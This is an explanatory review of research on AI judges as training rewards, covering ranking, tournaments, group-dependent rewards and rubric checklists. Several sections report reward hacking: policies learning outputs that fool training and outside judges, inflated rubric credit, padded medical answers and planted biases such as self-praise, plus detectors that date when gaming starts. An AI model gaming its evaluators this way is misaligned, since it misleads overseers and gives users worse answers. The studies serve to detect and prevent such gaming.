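A judge that ranks ordinary answers well may fail on the unusual answers that a model can learn to produce during training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict its scores. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, while others gave a score straight away. They then trained policies with GRPO, using the judges' probability-weighted scores as rewards, without a KL penalty.

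Policies trained with judges that didn't reason showed the usual pattern of reward hacking. Their rewards kept rising, but after a while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges also reached very high scores from gpt-oss-120b, even on new prompts, so by the experiment's own measure the reasoning judges had prevented reward hacking.

The outputs showed that the policies had found a systematic way to get high marks from a judge for poor responses. The method worked on the small judge used in training, on gpt-oss-120b and on GPT-4.1, which played no part in training. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred the output of one such policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This placed the Llama model above much stronger models.

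The judge's instructions already contained a rule against outputs designed to win high marks, because an early trial had produced some. Checking with a second judge didn't expose the problem either, which fits the evidence that AI judges share many errors. The usual test of a judge also failed to predict it. After training, the judges with and without reasoning agreed about equally well with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of ordinary answers, yet they produced very different policies. The researchers discovered the deception by reading the policies' outputs.

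## AI judges that rank answers against one another

A judge that gives two answers 8 out of 10 may still be able to pick the better one. GRPO uses only the score differences within a group of answers, so when scores bunch together, one option is to show the judge the answers together and ask it to rank them. The judge may then separate similar answers by something other than quality.

### The same judges scoring, comparing and ranking

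In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) tested this on 2,046 short descriptions of what a simulated spacecraft did as it tried to land, divided into 279 groups. The simulator's reward determined the correct order. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each description from 0 to 10, compared some of them in pairs, and ranked whole groups with ties allowed. The table shows how often each method ordered a pair correctly, counting a tie as half right.

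| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing two | Pairs with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

The stronger judge, Flash, was slightly better than the weaker one at ranking descriptions but slightly worse at scoring them, because its scores bunched at the two ends of the scale. It gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9. When it ranked the same descriptions, only 2.7% of pairs tied.

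Ties probably explain only part of the gap. When Flash gave two descriptions different scores, the scores were right about 61% of the time. Ranking was right more often than that across all the pairs, including the tied ones.

Some of the errors behind the 66% accuracy come from the answer key. When one craft crashed and the other didn't, both judges ranked the pair correctly essentially every time. They did much worse at separating craft that had come to rest from craft that had run out of time. Most of the latter were already standing still on both legs, and the simulator withheld the landing bonus only because their engines were still firing slightly, a rule the judges' instructions didn't mention. When the true rewards of two descriptions were nearly equal, all three methods did little better than chance.

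### When style decides the comparison

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether an answer's tone affects AI judges' comparisons more than their ratings. The judges were four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred on MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more ingratiating, without changing its facts or mistakes.

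After the rewrite, the answer that had previously lost won about 35% of the comparisons. When the judges instead rated each answer on its own, on a scale of 1 to 7, the order flipped in only 9% of cases. The three styles had almost the same effect.

A second test used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Both answers in each pair followed every rule and differed only in style. The judges had instructions to consider only the rules and could declare a tie. They gave the two answers equal ratings in 85% to 93% of pairs, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

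Ratings are stable partly because judges compress scores into a narrow range. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never change its order. Compression can't be the whole explanation, though, because when Tripathi and colleagues made an answer assertive and had it break one or two of the three rules, comparisons became much less accurate, while ratings still put the compliant answer first about as often as before. The 35% figure is less clear-cut because the rewriting may have improved some MT-Bench answers, in which case a flip isn't a mistake. The study also used judge models from 2024 and left out the GPT family.

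When a judge can't declare a tie, any difference between two answers, however small, counts as a full win. Suppose four answers are equally good and differ only in how confident they sound. Accurate ratings would be equal, so the group would produce no update. If the judge ranks the answers by confidence, they beat 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the others, and GRPO gives them the same advantages as answers that deserved ratings of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The policy is then trained to sound confident as strongly as if the more confident answers had been better.

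Forcing a judge to put answers in order does much less harm if it decides close calls at random. Yu proves that errors concentrated near ties do not change the direction of the average update, provided they are as likely to favour one answer as the other. In training runs on the landing task, reversing a random 25% of all comparisons cut the final score from 262 to 70, while reversing the same share mainly among near-ties cut it only to 258. A bias towards whichever item came first was also fairly harmless, with a score of 250, because the order of presentation was unrelated to the policy's actions.

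When an AI judge prefers assertive answers, its errors add up over training instead of cancelling. The model being trained controls its own tone, and each close call that goes to the more assertive answer pushes it to be more assertive.

### From an order to a reward

Training needs numbers, and the simplest way to get them from an order is a win rate, the share of the other answers that an answer beats, with a tie counting as half a win. For a group of n answers,

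reward = ( answers ranked lower + ½ × answers tied ) / ( n − 1 )

Suppose a judge puts A first, B and C level in second place, and D last.

| Answer | Ranked lower | Tied | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3/3 = 1 | +1.41 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.5/3 = 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.5/3 = 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0/3 = 0 | −1.41 |

If the judge had to choose between B and C, one would get 0.67 and the other 0.33, and training would favour the first over the second. If it ranks all four answers equally, each gets 0.5 and the group produces no update.

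Ranking avoids the problem of unequal gaps on a rating scale by using only the order of the answers. Whether the judge would have scored four answers 9.1, 9, 9 and 8.9 or 10, 5, 5 and 1, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This undoes the compression of scores whenever the order is right, but it also discards distances that matter. In Yu's example, one action always earns 0, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and loses 20 otherwise. The second action loses 1.1 on average but wins 90% of comparisons with the first, so training on win rates favours it. Training with GRPO on ordinary numerical rewards also led to the gamble in all 20 of Yu's trial runs. Division by the spread caused this, as it did the overconfident forecasts, and removing it led to the safe action.

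A judge's ranking of two answers can also depend on which other answers are shown with them. Tripathi and colleagues showed two Llama 3 models three answers at a time, then replaced one with a different answer. In 7% to 17% of cases, the order of the other two changed. Comparing two answers at a time avoids this but can produce contradictions. In 8% to 11% of cases, a model preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

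One compromise between ranking and scoring is to show the judge the whole group of answers and ask it to score each one. In *AffectOmni* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a judge compares four explanations of the emotions in a video before giving each a score from 1 to 10. The trained model answered 71.9% of questions on one benchmark correctly, compared with 69.2% for an earlier open model. Its training also included two new rewards, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring the explanations together.

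### Knockout tournaments

Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 calls to the judge. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a knockout instead. The judge compares the answers in pairs, and each winner gets a point and goes through to the next round. One tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls and gives the answers 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. Rescaling the points so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0 gives rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 and four zeros.

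A single knockout tournament is a crude measure because, even with a perfect judge, the second-best answer has a one-in-seven chance of being drawn against the best in the first round and scoring zero. The method therefore repeats the tournament with new draws and adds up each answer's points before rescaling. In a less harsh version, the judge compares four answers at a time and advances two.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports with web searches, sampling eight reports for each question. The same judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with a list of criteria for each question, assigned every reward. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long reports, after one and two passes through the training data.

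| Reward | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores on separate criteria | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Separate criteria with GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all 28 pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Best of ten tournament designs | 52.3 | 55.1 |
| Average of the ten designs | 47.1 | 51.8 |

Two passes of training on a single overall score brought no improvement over the untrained model, which scored 32.1. Training on win rates did much better, which supports the case for comparison. But by the second pass, GDPO, which rescales each criterion separately within the group, had matched win rates without comparing any reports.

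The tournament's advantage is less certain. After two passes, the best design led GDPO by 4.4 points, but the average design led by only 1.1, and four of the ten scored below GDPO. More repeats did not reliably help. With matches of two, three repeats gave the best result after one pass, but the score fell to 47.8 after the second. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the same model judged the training and graded the test, so any habit it scores highly would be rewarded in both.

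Running the tournament three times took 21 calls per question and 68 hours of training, less than the 28 calls and 89 hours for judging every pair. Scoring the reports separately took about 11 hours.

Ranks may improve training even when the underlying judgements are no better. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) took the scores of two existing reward models, sorted them, and trained on the ranks alone. For four answers without ties, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. This conversion adds no information, because the order comes from the reward model's own scores, but it still improved writing in most of the subject areas they tested. They attribute this to reward-model scores having no fixed range, which means a few extreme values can distort the advantages in a group. A reward model that they trained to rank several answers together did best in most areas.

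### What a relative reward leaves out

Each comparison is worth one point, which goes to the winner or is split equally between the two answers. The average win rate in a group is therefore always one half, and a plot of it stays flat whether the policy is improving, not changing or getting worse. Yang and colleagues' rescaled points don't have a fixed average, but they also measure each report only against the others in its group. The researchers used the reward curve only to check that the software was working and measured progress with an outside test.

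As with GRPO's advantages, the best answer in a bad group scores as high as the best answer in a good one. If all four reports cite sources that don't exist, the one with the fewest invented sources still gets a reward of 1. This favours inventing fewer sources, but the reward doesn't mark the whole group as unacceptable. When the answers are all about equally bad, the judge's ranking may mean very little.

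Yu used an AI judge's rankings to train a policy to land a craft on the left half of the pad, a requirement that the simulator's usual reward ignores. Before training, the judge had picked the left-hand landing in 98% of test pairs. But an untrained policy hardly ever lands, so early in training the judge was mostly ranking crashes. In all five runs of the first attempt, the craft was still crashing every time at the end of training.

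Adding speeds and leg contact to the descriptions helped the judge rank clearly different crashes, but it ordered nearly equal ones correctly only 53% of the time. The new policies landed in 27% of attempts, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective. They did learn the extra requirement: when they avoided crashing, they ended on the left 99% of the time, compared with 52% for policies trained on the usual reward. The judge had been reliable on the distinction Yu tested beforehand, but was much less reliable on the distinctions that came up first in training.

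### Adding an absolute check

When a program can check part of an answer, developers can use the check to set the reward level and a ranking to separate the answers that pass. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, did this for questions about images. A correctness reward treats a right answer reached by faulty reasoning the same as one reached by sound reasoning. In their method, a judge sorts only the correct solutions into tiers, with ties allowed. The method then converts the tiers into win rates using the formula above and subtracts the average win rate.

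If A, B, C and D are the correct solutions in a group of eight, their win rates of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 become adjustments of +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Adding 1 for correctness gives rewards of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while the four wrong solutions get 0. The weakest correct solution stays half a point above any wrong one. The adjustments add up to zero, so the group's average reward is still the share of correct solutions, here 0.5. The reward curve can therefore show progress again.

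The experiment trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, and measured its accuracy and the share of its answers that were both correct and consistent with its reasoning.

| Training | Correct | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Correctness only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Correctness and a separate score for each solution | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Correctness and ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

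Training on correctness alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost none of the gain came with consistent reasoning. Adding an AI judge of the reasoning fixed most of this problem, whether the judge scored answers separately or ranked them against one another. Ranking did better than separate scores by 2.4 points, a modest gain compared with the benefit of judging the reasoning at all. A language model decided which answers were consistent, so those figures also depend on an AI judge.

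Ranking correct answers against one another can lead training to discourage some of them. If all four solutions in a group are correct, their average reward is 1, so a solution with a reward of 0.5 gets a negative advantage. Niu and colleagues limit this by setting a minimum advantage for correct answers. They also cap the advantage of wrong answers, which keeps the highest-ranked answer in a group with no correct ones from being reinforced too strongly.

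For tasks with a checkable answer, one method adds a bonus for a high rank to the correctness score, so that groups of answers that are all right or all wrong can still contribute to training. With correctness scores alone, the share of groups with mixed results fell below 40% late in training. On mathematics and logic tests, combining correctness with ranks worked better than using ranks alone. Both versions also produced shorter solutions than GRPO and three of its variants, but the ranking rule favoured shorter correct answers, so brevity was partly a direct target.

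### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Win rates and some other rewards depend on the other answers in the group. For example, a developer who wants varied output may give each answer a bonus for differing from the rest. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with such rewards, GRPO optimises a different objective from the one the developer specified.

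The problem comes from the baseline, the group's average reward, which GRPO subtracts from each answer's reward. This is harmless when each reward depends only on its own answer. But with a diversity bonus, an unusual answer raises the other answers' bonuses as well as its own. That raises the average, so the increase in the others' bonuses counts against the unusual answer.

Call own(y) the reward that answer y can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total that its G − 1 groupmates can expect when y is in the group. Gao and colleagues prove that, apart from the size of the step, the average update in each method is the average over sampled answers of

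( own(y) + α × ext(y) ) × gradient of log(probability of y)

The methods differ only in α. Maximising the group's average reward requires α = +1, which counts an answer's effect on the other answers' rewards in full. A baseline that doesn't depend on the group gives α = 0, which ignores that effect. GRPO without the division by the spread has α = −1/(G − 1), which makes the bracket an answer's own expected reward minus the average expected reward of the other answers in its group. Training therefore favours answers that score higher than the others in their group, including by lowering the others' rewards.

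For a bonus that depends on how much two answers differ, GRPO keeps only the fraction

(G − 2) / ( 2(G − 1) )

of the intended weight. That is a third with four samples, 43% with eight, and never as much as half. With two samples it is zero, because both answers get the same bonus and subtracting the average removes it. Dividing by the spread can't bring it back.

The proposed correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with what it adds to the group. If R(group) is the sum of all the rewards, the advantage is

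R(group) − G/(G − 1) × R(group without this answer)

where the program recalculates the second sum as if the answer had never been there. For bonuses built from pairs of answers, this needs no further calls to a judge, but if a judge scores the group as a whole, it takes one extra call per answer. With two samples, removing one leaves nothing to compare, so the method subtracts an estimate of the expected total instead.

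### Matching survey answers with two samples

The clearest test used GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in many countries answered survey questions. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would, so its answers over many samples should match the spread of answers in that country. With two samples, an answer's reward was twice the share of people who gave it, minus 1 if both samples gave the same answer.

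Suppose 60% of a country answers yes to a question and 40% answers no, and a model's answers are rewarded in pairs. When the two answers differ, the yes gets 1.2 and the no gets 0.8. When they match, two yeses get 0.2 each and two noes get −0.2 each. GRPO subtracts the pair's average reward from each answer's reward, so in mixed pairs the yes has an advantage of +0.2 and the no −0.2, while in matching pairs every answer has an advantage of zero. The penalty for agreeing therefore has no effect on the update, and training pushes the model towards yes until it gives no other answer.

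A mixed pair totals 2, two yeses total 0.4 and two noes total −0.4. If the model says yes 80% of the time, adding a yes gives an expected total of 0.72 and adding a no gives 1.52, so Team-GRPO pushes the model towards no. At 60%, which is the country's own split, both give 1.04 and Team-GRPO favours neither answer.

The trained models behaved as predicted. The error in the table is the sum of squared differences between the model's shares and the country's, on questions the model had not seen in training. The untrained model's error was 0.20.

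| Method | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With groups of two samples, GRPO made the model much worse than before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the trained model's samples gave the same answer. Larger groups prevented this collapse, but the error was still more than twice Team-GRPO's.

A test on open-ended requests gave a similar result. The reward multiplied quality by a diversity bonus, again with two samples. Out of ten answers to the same request, the untrained model gave 4.3 distinct ones on average, the GRPO model 2.7 and the Team-GRPO model 4.6. GRPO's individual answers scored higher for quality (9.0 compared with 8.5) because the policy had concentrated on its best answer. Raising the weight of the diversity bonus made GRPO's answers more alike, since it only magnified the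 difference in quality between two unlike answers.

These results apply less widely than the failure at two samples might suggest. Ordinary correctness rewards are unaffected, because one answer doesn't change what the others earn. For a simple diversity bonus, multiplying its weight by 3 with four samples, or by 7/3 with eight, gives GRPO the right average update. Using a baseline from outside the group cut the survey error to 0.13. An existing method that scores sets of answers matched Team-GRPO wherever it could run, but it can't run with groups of two. The survey test had a known target and single-letter answers, and both training tests used one 9-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty.

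Developers also should not apply the correction to win rates, because the win rates in a group always add up to the same total. No answer can raise that total, so a method that rewards answers for raising it gets no training signal. When developers judge quality by rank, they want to reward an answer for beating the others in its group. A reward that combines win rates with a diversity bonus would need GRPO's baseline for the win rates and Team-GRPO's for the bonus.

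## Checklists of criteria as rewards

A ranking records which answer is better but not why. Developers can instead break quality into a checklist, called a rubric, and have an AI judge decide whether an answer meets each item. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to medical and scientific questions, many of which have no single answer that a program could check.

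### From verdicts to a reward

Each prompt has its own rubric. Gunjal and colleagues gave a language model the question and a reference answer, and the model wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. For criterion k, with weight w(k), the judge's verdict v(k) is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

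reward = Σ w(k) v(k) / (sum of the positive weights)

An answer that meets every criterion scores 1, however long the rubric is. All the weights in this study are positive, because an answer meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the fault. Other rubrics give faults negative weights, which lower the numerator but don't count in the denominator. With only one criterion, the formula reduces to right-or-wrong grading.

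The weights also determine which criteria can offset others. Meeting two important criteria (combined weight 1.4) more than offsets missing an essential one (1.0), as does meeting four optional ones (1.2).

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows results on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics that doctors wrote.

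| What the judge saw besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

In all five cases, the judge gave the answer one overall rating. The researchers also tried using the formula to add up separate verdicts, but an overall rating from a judge that could see the rubric worked better. Much of the benefit therefore comes from telling the judge what to look for, and small judges gained the most. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so it may favour models trained with them.

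### An error that is on no list

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, such as recommending fluids, naming a suitable medicine and listing warning signs, but none that covers the dose. A long, padded answer that gives too high a dose meets nine criteria and earns a reward of 0.9. A shorter answer with the right dose meets six and earns 0.6. If both answers start equally likely and β is 0.1, maximising the penalised objective raises the padded answer's probability to 95%.

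Every verdict in this example is correct, so a better judge would return the same rewards. Adding a criterion for an unsafe dose with a weight of −4 would lower the padded answer's score to (9 − 4)/10 = 0.5 and put the sounder answer ahead. With a weight of −2, the padded answer would still win, 0.7 to 0.6. Whoever writes the rubric has to foresee the error and give it enough weight.

A reward can also go wrong because the judge credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures wrongly credited criteria and omitted criteria separately.

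### Criteria wrongly credited

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 scientific ones. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used gpt-oss-120b, a stronger open model. A panel of three judges that had no influence on training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the answers against the same rubrics. Because the answers, rubrics and weights were the same, any gap between the training judge's reward and the panel's had to come from differences in their verdicts.

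On answers from the starting model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors gave answers too much credit. In 19.8% of scientific verdicts, it credited a criterion that the panel rejected, and in 4.4% it rejected one that the panel credited.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. To measure how much of the new reward was undeserved, the researchers compared saved versions of the policy 25 steps apart. They calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge had newly credited were rejected by all three panel judges.

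| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine, so the problem was not limited to a small model.

The starting levels of 39% and 63% partly reflect the judge's ordinary mistakes, so the increase is better evidence of gaming. The increase may also occur because a policy that stops improving earns fewer deserved new credits, so erroneous verdicts that happen to change between versions make up more of the total. But the policy's answers did get worse on HealthBench, an outside test. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

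The researchers used other language models to classify the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the judge had accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In 35%, it had credited something that the answer only implied or left incomplete, and in 29% it had accepted a related point in place of the exact one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both models.

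The panel makes mistakes too. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 for agreement with human experts, where 100 is perfect, on about 3,200 expert verdicts per subject. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel's members. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the credits in the gpt-oss-120b runs.

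Running three leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely those answers were when the policy was given only the question. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to cover the criteria without being given them. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no signal to stop the runs that used GPT-4o-mini.

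### What a stronger judge did not fix

To find out what the rubrics omitted, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy from the gpt-oss-120b run with the starting model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale of 1 to 7.

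| Quality | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics encouraged longer answers because 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

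Longer answers contained more factual claims and more wrong ones. As the policy met more inclusion criteria on a prompt, the number of wrong claims tended to rise, but the proportion of wrong claims did not. This fits the fever example, where the padded answer says more and so has more chances to make a mistake that doesn't lower its score.

Using the stronger judge reduced the fall in the overall rating from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model when judged without rubrics.

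No people compared the answers in this test. Even without the rubrics, the judges had instructions that listed five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to pay special attention to factual errors. Part of the reversal therefore comes from replacing rubrics that ignored length with instructions that penalised it.

The evidence about rubric design is also indirect. HealthBench's own rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, and the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench prompts. That is the expected direction, but the prompts differed as well, and no run varied the balance of the criteria to test its effect. Each configuration had only one training run.

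### Dating the start of gaming

It is hard to say when gaming begins if nobody knows a judge's biases in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL, in which they plant one known bias in the reward:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers record the bonus separately from the rest of the reward, so they can see when the policy starts to collect it. They count gaming as starting at the first step where both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature pass set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting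 step.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two tasks: following instructions and answering medical questions. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any gaming started. This ratio is the odds that a successful answer had the feature, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Early odds ratio | Gaming starts at step |
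|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, gaming started earlier when the feature was more closely associated with good answers. A likely reason is that training for quality also makes such a feature more common, so the policy earns the bonus more often. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. In the two runs without gaming, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover.

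Once gaming had started, it usually spread quickly. The format bias was the exception, probably because the format was hard for the model. When asked directly, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Gaming also made the policies worse at their tasks. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training without a planted bias, and only 36.1% after training with the self-praise bias. This damage did not always show up in scores on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers. After training on instructions, the self-praise model was much worse at following instructions than the model trained without a planted bias, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 to 8.5.

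The known dates can also be used to test detectors. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each run, but not the separate bonus. The best version of the agent compared early answers with late ones and dated the start of gaming to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of the six runs. Gaming occurred in all six, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Each run also had a single large planted bias, whereas a real judge has several smaller ones.

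### True or false, or a mark out of ten

A judge can mark each criterion true or false, or rate how well the answer meets it. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026). They trained two small policies, each with two different judges, and tested every result on four sets of medical and scientific questions.

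True/false verdicts produce many ties, because any two answers that meet the same number of equally weighted criteria get the same reward. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a tie rate, the share of answer pairs in a group that have equal rewards. In their example, six of eight answers have a reward of 0.8, one has 0.6 and one has 0. The six tied answers form 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the tie rate is 54%.

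This group still produces an update. GRPO gives each of the six tied answers an advantage of +0.47, the next answer −0.28 and the last −2.56. Training steers the model away from the worst answer but can't favour the best of the six. Ratings could separate the six if, for example, one answer explained a warning sign fully and another barely mentioned it.

Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and reduced the share of groups with no differences in seven of them. They led to a higher average test score in 10 of the 16 comparisons: seven of the eight with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, but only three of the eight with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

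In 11 of the 16 comparisons, the gap between the two methods was small, at most one standard deviation across repeated runs (using the larger of the two methods' deviations). Of the five larger gaps, four favoured ratings. This is some evidence for using ratings with a capable judge, but not with every judge.

Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of ratings and true/false verdicts by comparing both with the majority verdict of three stronger models. Ratings weren't consistently more accurate. With gpt-oss-20b, they were less accurate in all four settings but led to better policies in most cases, possibly because the extra distinctions between answers outweighed the loss of accuracy. Ratings were also more repeatable in seven of eight settings, which leaves less noise for GRPO to magnify.

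When the judge gave true/false verdicts, asking for the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons. The researchers suggest that when a weak judge writes its explanation first, a mistake in it can lead to a wrong verdict.

### Rescaling each criterion before adding

Even when a judge or program gives graded scores, a criterion whose scores all lie close together has little influence on the total. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of copying text from an image, where an answer with one mistake and another with ten can both score above 0.9. The paper's method, like GDPO, rescales each criterion's scores within the group before adding them.

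The method uses a pass threshold to prevent a group of failures from receiving full marks. If all the scores on a criterion are above the threshold, the method spreads them between 0.5 and 1, so 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all are below it, the range is 0 to 0.5. If there are scores on both sides, the range is 0 to 1.

Yu and colleagues also stop minor criteria from making up for essential ones. An answer gets no reward if its rescaled score is below 0.5 on any essential criterion or below 1 on two or more. With the rescaling, a good answer can fail because of the others sampled with it, as in a forced distribution. For example, an answer with raw scores of 0.95 on two essential criteria gets no reward if the group's scores on both range from 0.92 to 0.98, but it would pass both if 0.95 were the group's highest score.

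The method also reduces how often criteria are wrongly credited. Where a criterion has an exact answer, such as a time or a number, a language model only extracts the value from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model sees neither the correct value nor the image, so it can't fill in what the policy left out. On answers that discussed a problem but never gave a final answer, removing the program raised the rate of false credit from 11.5% to 15.1%. Giving the language model the correct value and the image raised it to 15.7%.

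Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, and averaged its accuracy over 15 benchmarks. The starting model scored 73.5.

| Training data | Right-or-wrong reward | Rubric method |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the rescaling contributed. The researchers also chose the best saved version of each model by its score on the same benchmarks, which somewhat inflates the results for both rewards.

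### Weighting judges and dropping disagreements

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) kept the rubrics fixed and varied the judge. As in the best version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, each judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating. Qwen3-4B-Base scored between 29.6% and 33.9% on HealthBench after training, depending on which of five judges was used, up from 25.7% before training.

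They then combined two judges, using each one's probability-weighted score on a scale from 1 to 5 and giving more weight to the more confident judge. A judge's confidence depends on how widely its probabilities are spread over the marks:

1 / (1 + variance of the marks)

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a score of 4, while another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The first has a variance of 0 and a confidence of 1. The second has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The weighted average is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5 = 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

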